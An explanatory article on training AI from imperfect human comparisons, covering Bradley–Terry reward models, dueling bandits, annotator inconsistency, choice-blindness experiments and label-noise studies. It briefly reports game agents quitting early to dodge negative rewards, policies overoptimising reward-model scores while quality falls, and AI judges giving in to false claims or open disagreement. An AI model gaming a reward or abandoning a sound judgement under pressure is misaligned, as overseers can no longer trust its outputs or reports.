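# Learning from imperfect human comparisons: reward models and dueling bandits

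## Comparisons, choice models and two ways of learning from them

Learning from human comparisons is a way of training an AI system. People look at two options, such as two chatbot answers, two pages of search results or two summaries of the same article, and pick the one they think is better. An algorithm then estimates from many such picks what people value. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT. Developers fit a scoring model to people's choices and then train a language model to earn high scores. A second method, the dueling bandit, began in web search in 2009. Its algorithm also decides which pair to show next and is penalized for every poor option it shows.

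Both methods need an assumption about how a person's choices relate to what the person values. People get tired, share prejudices, misread the options and contradict themselves. The usual assumption accounts for some of these failings much better than others.

### Why people compare instead of giving marks

Researchers use human judgement in reinforcement learning because goals are hard to write down. Ordinarily, a system learns by trial and error, and a designer has to supply a reward function, a formula that turns behaviour into a number. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) ask what this formula would be for a household robot, and collect cases in which a reasonable-looking formula backfired. In some of these, game-playing agents quit early to avoid negative rewards. In 2011, two research groups independently proposed inferring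 the objective from people's preferences between behaviours instead.

People could also give each output a numerical score, such as 5.6. Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, thought it unclear how to get such scores reliably from search engine users. Raw clicks are misleading because people click on whatever is near the top of the page. But an experimenter can mix the results of two search engines into one list and see which engine's results attract the clicks, which reliably shows which engine the user prefers. Some qualities have no natural scale. Yue, Broder and colleagues give the taste of food as an example in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*. Two people who like a soup equally may score it 7 and 5, but both can say which of two soups is better.

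There is a further reason to use comparisons for language models. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised November 2026) treats comparison as the standard form of preference data, and gives the intuition that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. A judge may therefore choose well between two answers even if they could not have written either.

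A bare choice between two answers does not show how much better the winner was. Some developers therefore ask people to rate the pair on a five-point or eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though Anthropic's early RLHF work, like other projects, reduced these ratings to a win or loss before fitting scores. A comparison also measures only relative quality, so if both answers are wrong, the less wrong one wins.

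### Human comparisons in the training of current models

Early post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, centred on RLHF. For InstructGPT, OpenAI fitted the scoring model on comparisons for 33,000 prompts, then used its scores to train the language model on 31,000 prompts. Developers now use other sources of reward as well. In mathematics and programming, a program can check an answer against a known solution or run the code. For open-ended tasks, an AI judge can mark an answer against a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, and combine the marks into one reward. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), rubrics extend the method beyond tasks with checkable answers but make training depend strongly on the quality of the judge. Anthropic's Constitutional AI similarly takes its feedback from a model that applies written principles.

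Developers still use human comparisons. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, describes human feedback as still central to post-training, even though developers also train on synthetic data generated from written specifications. The main reason, given by Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, is that many realistic language tasks are hard to check reliably with an automatic method. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists "preference selection" among the ways crowd workers help to improve the company's models.

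It is unclear how much weight those selections carry. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), most providers depend heavily on RLHF but disclose little about the process, and Lambert says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. The trend seems clearer, since the edition of his book published by Manning describes AI-generated data as increasingly replacing human annotation. But an AI judge that picks between two answers still produces a comparison, and it can be wrong in the same direction repeatedly. Much of the mathematics of imperfect judges applies to it unchanged.

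### From value to choice

The models start from a person's true preference, or latent utility: the value *u* that the person would assign to an option after seeing it clearly and judging it carefully. Nobody observes this number. What connects it to behaviour is a link function, written σ, which turns a difference in utility into a probability of choosing one option:

P(a beats b) = σ(u(a) − u(b))

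A link function rises from 0 to 1 as the difference in utility grows, and it is symmetric: σ(x) = 1 − σ(−x). Each of two equally good options is therefore chosen with probability 1/2. The usual choice is the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which gives the Bradley–Terry model. In the model's original form, each option has a positive strength *p*, and *a* wins with probability p(a)/(p(a) + p(b)). Writing each strength as e^u gives the logistic form. The log-odds of a choice, meaning the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of choosing *a* and *b*, then equal the difference in utility. Yue and colleagues describe a Gaussian alternative, in which each option's apparent quality follows a bell curve around its mean and the person takes whichever looks better at that moment.

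People differ in how faithfully their choices follow their values, and a rationality parameter β expresses this:

P(a beats b) = σ(β × (u(a) − u(b)))

If *a* is better than *b* by 1, a person chooses *a* 73% of the time at β = 1, 95% at β = 3, and 52.5% at β = 0.1, which in a small sample can't be distinguished from guessing. At β = 0 the choices carry no information. The number of comparisons needed to find the better option grows with the inverse square of its lead over 50%, so a low β slows learning more than these percentages suggest. At β = 0.1 the lead is 2.5 points instead of 23, so a learner needs about 86 times as many comparisons as at β = 1.

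Choices reveal only differences in utility, since adding 10 to every option's utility doesn't change the choice probabilities. Tripling all the utilities and dividing β by three also gives the same predictions, so choices alone can't separate β from the scale of the utilities. Training code for reward models usually leaves β out, which in effect sets it to 1 for everybody, so the scale of the fitted scores reflects both β and utility.

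### Four kinds of imperfection

A diner who wants the soup might tick the box for the salad because the waiter is in a hurry. Random slips like this favour neither dish, so they pull the observed shares towards 50–50 without changing which dish leads. The parameter β describes them well, and with enough diners we can still recover the right order.

Now suppose that visitors to a baking contest tend to favour whichever cake they taste first. This is a shared bias, and asking more visitors only measures it more precisely. Lambert's list of biases in people judging chatbots includes a liking for long answers, flattery, certain formatting and a good opening. Suppose answer A is better than B by 1, but B is longer, and every judge unwittingly credits B with 2 extra points for its length. B now looks better by 1, so under the logistic model 73% of judges choose it. Judges without this bias would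 give the same data if B really were better by 1. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that the standard model with a single β treats every departure from a person's values as uniform noise. The model therefore cannot tell these two cases apart.

A traveller books a hotel because of its wide-angle photographs and arrives to find a tiny room. She misjudged what the option was worth, though her preference for large rooms was sound and she did not misclick. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2024) models this kind of error, a misperception, as an extra term *c* inside the link function, so that *a* wins with probability σ(u(a) − u(b) + c). The link function still accounts for random slips, but it is now applied to the wrong difference. Misperception can fade as the traveller learns from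 experience. It can also be widely shared, if all the guests saw the same photographs, and it then acts as a shared bias, so the categories overlap somewhat.

A shopper's choices are inconsistent if she picks the cheap phone over the mid-range one, the mid-range one over the expensive one, and the expensive one over the cheap one. If she means all three choices, they can't be represented by giving each phone a single fixed score. Changing one answer when asked again is much weaker evidence against fixed scores, because slips alone can cause it. At β = 1 and a utility gap of 1, slips will lead a person who faces the same pair twice to give different answers 39% of the time (2 × 0.731 × 0.269).

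### What makes a choice an error

A choice is mistaken only relative to some standard. At least three standards are possible: what the person would choose on reflection, what they would choose with full information, and what an expert's criterion selects.

Horter and colleagues rely on the first. They assume that people hold true preferences which a cognitive bias can obscure, and they try to recover what a person would have said without the bias. Their main illustration is the Linda problem, from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, which cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In this case, reflection and expertise lead to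 the same answer. One of the two datasets in Horter and colleagues' experiments consists of 205 multiple-choice questions of this general sort, each with a known correct answer. Its makers developed it with a psychologist and a medical data expert.

Cheng and colleagues are closer to the full-information standard. Their user acts on an estimate of each option's value, and the error is the distance between that estimate and the option's true average value.

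These standards can easily conflict. A patient may prefer a plain explanation of a diagnosis to a more exact one. A specialist would call that a mistake, but the patient would make the same choice again when fully informed and after a week's thought. It also matters when people are asked. According to *Who's in Charge?*, most preference datasets record short-term preferences, which can differ from a user's long-term interests. Kim and colleagues note that people often judge a response by what they expect it to lead to and by the alternatives they can imagine, so a choice that looks irrational under a model of immediate value may be sensible under a better model. Disagreement between people isn't evidence of error either if they want different things.

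"Error" has a clear meaning in the Linda problem but may have none in a choice between two poems. Most of the theory assumes that a true utility exists and defines error as departure from it. That is reasonable for studying what a learner could recover in principle, but anyone applying a result to actual annotators needs another standard for what counts as an error.

### Fitting a score and then optimising it

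The standard reward-model pipeline starts from a language model that can already follow instructions.

1. **Collect pairs.** The model produces two answers to each prompt, and a person marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. Answers from the current model, or from a close relative, work better than answers from unrelated models, whose writing has different patterns.
2. **Fit scores by maximum likelihood.** The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number *r* for a prompt and an answer. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).
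3. **Optimise a policy.** The policy is the language model itself, seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. It produces answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

In the second step, the loss for a pair is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.31 if the chosen answer is ahead by 1, and 1.31 if it is behind by 1, so confident disagreement with a recorded choice is penalized heavily. Suppose 100 people compare the same two answers and 73 choose A. The best-fitting gap is then log(73/27), or 0.99, which is close to the utility gap of 1 that produces a 73% share at β = 1. The 27 choices of B don't distort the estimate as long as they are slips, and without them the model could not learn that the gap is 1 rather than 5.

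The third step maximises

average reward − (1/λ) × KL(policy, starting policy)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those at the start, and λ is the optimisation strength. The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(λr) and rescales so that the total is 1. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, the better-scoring one ends at 73% for λ = 1 and at 95% for λ = 3. The figures match the earlier ones because the formula is the same logistic curve, but λ concerns the training and β concerns the judge. Many papers unhelpfully use the letter β for λ or for its inverse.

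The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what people want. Lambert writes that when training pushes too hard to raise the reward model's scores, the scores usually keep rising while the quality of the answers, on separate tests or in people's judgement, eventually falls. Kaufmann and colleagues mention that separating score-fitting from policy training lets developers test the reward model by itself and use it to score any number of answers that no person has seen; however, a flaw in the scores affects all of those answers too.

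### The dueling bandit

In the pipeline above, showing an annotator two bad answers costs nothing beyond the annotator's time. A search engine that shows its users bad results does harm while it learns. Yue and Joachims built this cost into the problem. "Bandit" is the traditional name for problems in which a learner must try options repeatedly to find out which pays best, after the slot machine or one-armed bandit, and a "duel" is one comparison. The protocol runs for T rounds:

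1. The learner picks two options, *a* and *b*. It may pick the same option twice.
2. A person chooses between them, and *a* wins with probability σ(u(a) − u(b)), independently of earlier rounds.
3. The learner finds out which option won, and nothing else. Utilities and probabilities stay hidden.
4. The learner uses the result to pick the next pair.

The measure of failure is regret. With *a\** for the best option, and with aₜ and bₜ for the pair in round *t*, the total regret is

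R(T) = sum over t = 1, …, T of [σ(u(a\*) − u(aₜ)) + σ(u(a\*) − u(bₜ)) − 1]

Each σ term is the share of people who would have preferred the best option to one of the options shown. If both options fall short of the best by 1, the regret for the round is 2 × 0.731 − 1 = 0.46. If one is the best option and the other falls short by 1, the regret is 0.23. Showing the best option twice adds no regret, but it also provides no information, since a comparison of an option with itself is equally likely to go either way. A learner therefore has to incur regret early to gather information, and stop once it has enough. Yue and colleagues also define a weak regret, which counts only the better option of each pair.

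For options that vary continuously, such as the settings of a ranking formula, Yue and Joachims proposed a method that keeps a current candidate, tries a nearby point in a random direction, and takes a small step that way if the new point wins. Assuming that utility has a single smooth peak, they proved that expected regret grows no faster than T^(3/4). In simulations the method did about as well as a rival that was given the exact winning probabilities, even though it received only wins and losses. For a fixed list of K options, Yue and colleagues proved that regret grows much more slowly, in proportion to K log T divided by the best option's winning margin over the runner-up. Their proof requires that the options form a consistent ranking.

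These rates matter more than the exact totals. The table below compares them without constant factors, except in the last row, which uses the 0.46 from the example.

| Growth of regret | Total after 10,000 rounds | Total after 1,000,000 rounds | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| √T | 100 | 1,000 | falls from 0.01 to 0.001 |
| T^(3/4) | 1,000 | 31,600 | falls from 0.1 to 0.03 |
| T | 4,600 | 460,000 | stays at 0.46 |

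Regret that grows like √T or T^(3/4) is sublinear, which means the average loss per round tends to zero. In the long run, almost all the options the learner shows are close to the best. Linear regret does not guarantee this. If a learner settles permanently on an option worse than the best by 1, its regret grows by 0.46 in every later round, however quickly it settled.

Imperfect judges make that outcome a real danger, because the choices the learner relies on may be wrong while regret is still calculated from true utilities. Cheng and colleagues keep the regret formula unchanged when they add misperception to the model. Their learner sees only what the misled user chose, but its regret depends on what that user would have valued.

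## How stable people's comparisons are

The choice models above allow people to make mistakes, but they assume that the underlying utility is fixed. If someone compares the same two answers on Monday and again on Thursday, only the mistakes should differ. Researchers can check this by asking people to repeat comparisons, but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators in the most widely used datasets rarely judge the same output twice.

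### Asking the same person again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had participants compare two chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, where one answer drew on stored facts about them and the other did not. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68%. A person who picks her favourite 80% of the time on each occasion would make the same choice twice in 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Reversals were probably rarer than 32%, because the scale included "about the same" and a move to the middle also counted as a change.

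People who first called an answer "much better" kept to it in 34 of 46 cases, compared with 17 of 29 for "slightly better". A link function predicts this difference, since mistakes are more common when the gap in utility is small. With so few cases, though, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Some changes of mind are improvements. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people rated AI answers during everyday use and rated 71 of the conversations again, about 44 hours later on average. Trust changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them. One participant had confidently relayed ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy before a colleague pointed out that the policy was no longer in force. The sample is tiny, and trust was the only one of five qualities to show a statistically significant change, and only narrowly (p = 0.045). But the policy example shows why a retest alone can't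 establish whether a changed rating reflects a slip or a correction.

Other changes suggest that the person had no opinion to begin with. In PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers from 1 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found that one annotator scored a chatbot's stock reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They call this a non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no view but has to give one. They distinguish it from a constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, one annotator scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, and may have found it balanced the first time and evasive the second.

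A non-attitude is a choice with β = 0, so a learner gains nothing from it, while a constructed preference still reflects some of what the person cares about. Ghafouri and colleagues judged 25 of 44 repeated ratings to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences. They had picked these 44 because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so we can't infer from the counts how common either kind is among annotations in general.

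### Agreement between people

Agreement between different people is easier to measure, and many more figures are available for it. Kaufmann and colleagues collect two early figures, one for summaries and one for answers to instructions. Anthropic published a lower figure in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the paper behind the widely used HH-RLHF dataset. Anthropic did not filter the crowdworkers for that dataset by agreement. *Safe RLHF* (2023) compares asking about helpfulness and safety separately with asking for one overall preference.

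The last column of the table is calculated from the observed agreement. If two judges have the same utilities and each independently picks the better answer with probability *p*, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Solving for *p* gives the accuracy that would produce the observed agreement.

| Source | Who judged what | Agreement | Implied *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufmann and colleagues | Researchers and annotators, summaries | 77% | 87% |
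| Kaufmann and colleagues | Screened annotators, answers to instructions | 73% | 84% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers, helpfulness only | 69% | 81% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers, safety only | 67% | 79% |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Researchers and crowdworkers, chatbot answers | 63% | 75% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers, one overall preference | 62% | 74% |

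These rates are close to the 68% at which people agreed with their own earlier answers after three days. The tasks differ too much for a firm comparison, but much of the apparent disagreement between people may be each person's own inconsistency. Some also comes from what annotators are asked to judge. Agreement in *Safe RLHF* was lower when annotators had to weigh helpfulness against safety themselves, presumably because they weighed them differently. Even "helpful" alone is ambiguous, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that one annotator may take it to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each could give the same answers every time, so a retest would not reveal that they interpret the word differently.

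The share of pairs on which annotators disagree can make their disagreement look more meaningful than it is. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref, a dataset with four judgements per pair, after excluding pairs on which nobody had a strong preference. Four judges who each pick the better answer 84% of the time would disagree on half of all pairs through mistakes alone.

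High agreement also needs careful interpretation. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for a dataset of 40,000 comparisons, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They collected three to five judgements per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and discarded the pair if even those were far apart. They credit the high figure partly to this filtering. Agreement also does not prove accuracy, since judges can share a bias.

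How people read may explain some of their errors. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 HH-RLHF pairs so that 300 annotators had to move the mouse over words to read them. Annotators often skipped the later parts of answers. In 54% of trials they re-read something, and those who re-read answers tended to agree more with other annotators. An annotator who misses the end of an answer misjudges its worth, and later sections cover models of such inattention.

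### Swapping the answer after the choice

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) borrowed a method from psychology. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two photographs of faces, secretly handed them the one they had turned down, and asked why they had picked it. People noticed 13% of the swaps at the time. In the rest, they often gave confident reasons for a choice they had not made, an effect known as choice blindness.

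Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After four of these choices, the next page showed only the rejected answer, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for a reason. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four. Nine of those 39 described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, so some people may have suspected it without saying so at the time.

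In 42 cases, the reason a participant wrote fitted the swapped answer on the screen. One participant had chosen an explanation that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, then saw an answer that called Lucifer a planet, and praised it as "specific and accurate". Another 71 reasons were too vague to match to either answer. But 69, or 34.5%, fitted the answer the person had originally chosen, so these people apparently remembered what they had liked about it, even though they did not object to the swap.

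Wu concludes that the way researchers ask for preferences shapes them, and that this undermines the signal RLHF relies on. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because a training dataset records the first click, and the swap came after it. Someone may compare two answers carefully, choose the better one, and half a minute later accept the other as their choice because of a lapse of memory or attention, or perhaps out of politeness towards a website that seems to have made a mistake. This does not show that the first choice was wrong, or that the person would choose differently if asked again. Wu leaves a retest to future work.

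Fifty people is also a small sample. Wu gives a 95% interval of 86% to 94% for undetected swaps, but each person did four of the 200 trials, so the true uncertainty is somewhat wider. AI models coded the explanations, with some manual checking. These limitations don't change the basic result that most people missed most swaps. It is less certain how often professional annotators would miss them, since their screens often keep both answers in view.

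Wu's study casts doubt on written explanations as a quality check. Wang and colleagues, for example, asked annotators to justify each choice in a sentence or two. In Wu's study, explanations after undetected swaps were as long as ordinary ones and took as long to write, so a fluent reason is weak evidence that someone thought carefully about the choice.

Participants in the study also agreed with the dataset's existing labels in only 56.1% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. If those labels favour the better answer 75% of the time, as the table suggests, the participants picked the better answer about 62% of the time. That is poor, though the calculation again treats every difference in taste as an error.

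### What wrong labels do to a reward model

To measure how much unreliable choices harm reward models, Wu trained two models on 160,800 HH-RLHF pairs after randomly swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of them. DeBERTa-v3-base has 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and Gemma-2-2B has 2 billion. Wu then measured each model's accuracy and margin on 8,552 pairs with their original labels. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer scores higher, and the margin is how much higher it scores on average.

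The Bradley–Terry model suggests that swapping labels at random shrinks the gap between two answers' scores without changing their order, as long as fewer than half the labels are swapped. If a fraction *s* is swapped, the better answer's lead over 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2*s*. An answer that 73% of people prefer therefore falls to 68% with 10% of labels swapped and to 59% with 30% swapped. The fitted utility gap halves at about 24% swapped labels when the true gap is 1, and at about 15% when it is 3.

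Wu's results broadly agree with this. The margin halved at 16.3% swapped labels for the smaller model and at 32.6% for the larger one. The smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 points at 10% swapped labels, 2.5 at 20%, 4.5 at 30% and 17.4 at 50%, where it reached chance. Wu describes accuracy as virtually unchanged below 50%, which is fair at 10% and perhaps at 20%. But with clean labels the model was only about 17 points better than guessing, so swapping 30% of them removed about a quarter of that advantage.

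Halved margins matter less than changes in the order of answers, because if every score shrinks by half, a developer can get the same policy by doubling the optimisation strength λ. A model trained with 10% of labels swapped ranked 11% of test pairs in the opposite order from the clean model. Accuracy barely changed, because about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. The test labels also contain errors, so some of these changes may be misclassified.

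These swaps came on top of the errors already in HH-RLHF. Wu estimates that 10 to 15% of the original labels were wrong, but if researchers and crowdworkers are equally fallible, 63% agreement between them implies an error rate of about 25%. Wu also points out that commercial reward models are usually much larger than these two and may tolerate more swapped labels, but results from two models aren't enough to tell.

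The random swaps resemble careless mistakes. Wu also tried swapping either the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins or the 30% with the largest. Swapping the small-margin pairs nearly eliminated the signal in both models, while swapping the large-margin pairs left most of it intact. In the smaller model, these swaps reversed 40% and 23% of preferences on test pairs, respectively.

The weak effect of reversing labels on clear pairs is surprising, since those labels conflict more with the model's predictions and incur a larger loss. Wu's explanation is that a reward model learns mostly from close pairs, which may be right but doesn't explain why reversing so many clear pairs had so little effect. The test is also harsher than indecision would be, because Wu reversed every close pair, while people who can't tell two answers apart will guess and get about half wrong. To reverse close pairs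 this way, a judge would need a consistent bias large enough to decide them but too small to affect clear ones. A mild preference for long answers would fit, at least where the worse answer is usually the longer one.

Finally, Wu used the smaller reward models for Best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and graded the picks with the clean reward model. Selection by the clean model raised the grade by 0.335, and the gain shrank as the share of swapped labels grew. With 50% of labels swapped, the gain was effectively zero, although the corrupted model's own scores kept rising with N.

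Both parts of that last result could be predicted without any data about people. Labels swapped half the time contain no information, so a model can't gain anything from them, and the highest of 64 scores will on average exceed the highest of two even if the scores are meaningless. But a reward model trained on noise is not random. With 50% of labels swapped, scores still had a rank correlation of 0.39 with answer length, so such a model tends to pick long answers. Methods that adjust the training loss for wrong labels, covered in a later section, work best when the errors have a known pattern.

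### AI judges as a replacement

Replacing people with AI models is an obvious remedy, and Wu tested fifteen of them as judges. After a model had chosen an answer and explained why, Wu falsely told it that it had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in between 4% and 33%. The models did far better than Wu's human participants, but unlike the participants, they could reread what they had written. When Wu had the models choose without giving reasons, DeepSeek-R1 went from accepting 1.5% of the false statements to 52%, though six models still caught nearly all of them. The models gave in much more often to open disagreement, at a median rate of 91% when told that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider. Most of the fifteen are now old, and newer models may resist better.

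In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an AI judge that could read a user's stored memories predicted which answer the user clearly preferred only 59.6% of the time. It also picked the personalised answer substantially more often than users did, which is a systematic bias rather than random error. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) documents large inconsistencies that depend on the wording of the question and the choice of model, and recommends checking AI judgements against human ones where possible. It does not test whether people would be more consistent on the same questions.

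### Removing inconsistent annotators

Another remedy is to keep human annotators but discard the unreliable ones. Ghafouri and colleagues tried this on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of each of 150 requests to an AI system on a scale from 0 to 100. They report that removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict, harmful or harmless, on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half also gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. If unreliability causes that difference, the errors make the dataset as a whole more permissive instead of cancelling out.

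The 18.6% figure is hard to reproduce from the details. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and took a majority vote. Compared with panels from the whole group, panels from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts (11%), and panels from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The headline figure may combine the two counts, which total 28 prompts (18.7%), but the second count comes from keeping only the inconsistent annotators, which is the opposite of filtering them out.

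Some changes would occur with any smaller group. When Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) built the dataset in *PluriHarms*, they aimed for 64% of prompts to be borderline, in the middle of their harm scale. On such prompts, a few different votes can change the majority. Ghafouri and colleagues compared only the two selected halves with the whole. They did not include panels from a random half of the annotators, which would have shown how many changes to expect by chance.

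Their measure of inconsistency is a bigger problem. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so they measured how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided this by the variation in random sets of that person's ratings. They took a ratio near 1, which means the theme made no difference to the ratings, as a sign of weak or absent preferences. But Li and colleagues wrote prompts that range from benign to plainly harmful. Someone who carefully judges how dangerous each request is, whatever its topic, could also have a ratio near 1, while someone who rates everything about self-harm as very harmful would look consistent. The filter may therefore favour people who judge by topic, who may simply be stricter.

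Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models. Screening annotators in advance seems unpromising because neither demographic nor psychological traits usefully predicted inconsistency. The researchers propose testing consistency more directly by repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. The test would detect people who answer at random but not those who are consistently wrong.

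### Beliefs about what the AI can do

People can also choose differently when neither the options nor their values have changed. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, asked people to help train a self-driving car by comparing pairs of driving videos. Both videos in a pair showed legal driving along the same route, but the car saved time in only one of them, for instance by overtaking a slow vehicle instead of staying behind it. Before the comparisons, one group saw a video of the car driving well, a second saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video.

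Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the analysis covered 46 from each group. People who had seen the crash chose the cautious clip more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta of 0.31). If we picked one person from each of these two groups at random, the one who saw the crash would be more cautious about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. Dandekar and colleagues counted only choices made with extreme confidence, so the effect on ordinary annotation could differ.

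When asked which skills the car should learn, people who saw the crash also wrote less favourably about its driving, which suggests that the crash changed their opinion of the car and didn't simply make them think about danger. If so, choosing the cautious clip is reasonable, because overtaking is only a good idea for a car that can get back into its lane. But if their belief about the car is wrong, the choice may be mistaken even though their values are sound, which is a misperception in the sense used earlier.

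Dandekar and colleagues simulated how an annotator's beliefs about an agent's abilities affect training. The agent crosses a grid with dangerous cliffs and makes a random move some fraction of the time, and the annotator compares routes while assuming some rate of random moves. When the agent made no random moves, training with an annotator who knew this earned an average return of 7.9, compared with 3.5 for an annotator who expected half the moves to be random. When the agent moved at random very often, the annotator who expected perfect control did worse than the one with accurate beliefs (−8.5 compared with −7.4), because the agent learned to walk close to the cliffs and fell off. Accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four rates of random moves, but at the 10% rate the annotator who assumed perfect control did better.

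They also prove a limit on the loss in a simplified setting without slips. If an annotator misjudges the long-run value of one action in one situation by δ, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where the discount factor γ is the weight given to reward one step later. At γ = 0.9, the limit is ten times the original error because the agent may return to the same situation repeatedly.

They advise developers to show annotators how the current system behaves before asking them to choose, and to repeat this as training changes the system. The demonstrations have to be representative, because showing only the successes would push annotators towards riskier choices, and no one could detect this from the resulting labels.

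## Reward models fitted to judges who miss things

An annotator who skims the end of an answer may miss the one sentence that makes it dangerous. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) analyzes how such lapses affect a reward model when some differences take more attention to notice than others. In the worst case, the model ranks a worse answer first even though most judges got every comparison right.

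### A model of limited attention

Xing starts from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people choose how much information to take in because doing so takes effort. Suppose a judge wants to pick the better of two answers, and each unit of information takes effort κ. The amount of information used is defined by how strongly the judge's choice depends on the evidence. A judge who always picks the first answer uses no information and spends no effort, while checking every fact takes a lot of effort.

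The best strategy for such a judge has a familiar form. Take the probability with which the judge would pick each answer out of habit, multiply it by e^(u/κ), where *u* is the answer's value, and rescale so that the two probabilities add up to 1. The best policy under a KL penalty follows the same formula, with its starting probabilities in place of the habits. Dividing one answer's probability by the other's and taking the logarithm gives

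log-odds of a over b = η + β × (u(a) − u(b))

The default tendency η is the log-odds of picking *a* from habit alone. The attention multiplier β equals 1/κ, so it is large when information is easy to get and close to zero when it is hard to get. Suppose judges would pick *a* 60% of the time from habit alone (η = 0.4), and *a* is better by 2. They pick it 92% of the time at β = 1, 71% at β = 0.25, and 60% at β = 0, where only habit affects the choice.

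Xing lets η and β vary from pair to pair, and lets η include the effects of order and formatting. The economic theory is stricter, because it ties a judge's habits to the judge's expectations and the cost of information. Xing says the theory motivates the equation but does not prove it. The results below depend only on the equation, so they hold whether β is low because of haste, poor eyesight or lack of expertise. The default acts like the misperception term in Cheng and colleagues' model.

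### Close pairs and hidden differences

Judges may split 55–45 because two answers are almost equally good, or because few judges notice a large difference between them. Xing describes the first kind of comparison as hard because close and the second as hard because hidden. For example, two summaries of an article may have a true difference in quality of 0.2 and an attention multiplier β of 1. Two answers about combining medicines may both read well, while one of them omits a dangerous interaction. Their true difference might be 4, but if few judges know what to look for, β might be 0.05. The log-odds are 0.2 in both cases, so a Bradley–Terry model scores the medical answers as almost equally good too.

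People do miss differences of this kind. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people evaluating fluent AI answers struggled to detect logical contradictions and subtle biases, and tended to fill in gaps themselves. But β is hard to measure for chatbot answers because nobody knows the true difference between them.

Simpler tasks avoid this problem. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes a 1969 experiment in which Tversky and Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan to pick the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others of equal area. The inmates picked it 85% of the time against a rectangle of similar shape, but only 67% of the time against one of a different shape. The difference in area was the same, so β was about 2.4 times as large for the similar shapes. β also varies between people. Xing reanalysed 31,854 choices in which 25 people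 judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, and found that the same difference had six times as much effect on the log-odds for the most sensitive person as for the least.

Raising the optimisation strength λ compensates for scores that shrink evenly, but not for differences that judges miss. In the medical example, making up for the missed difference would require a λ about 20 times as large, which would also magnify every trivial difference that judges see clearly.

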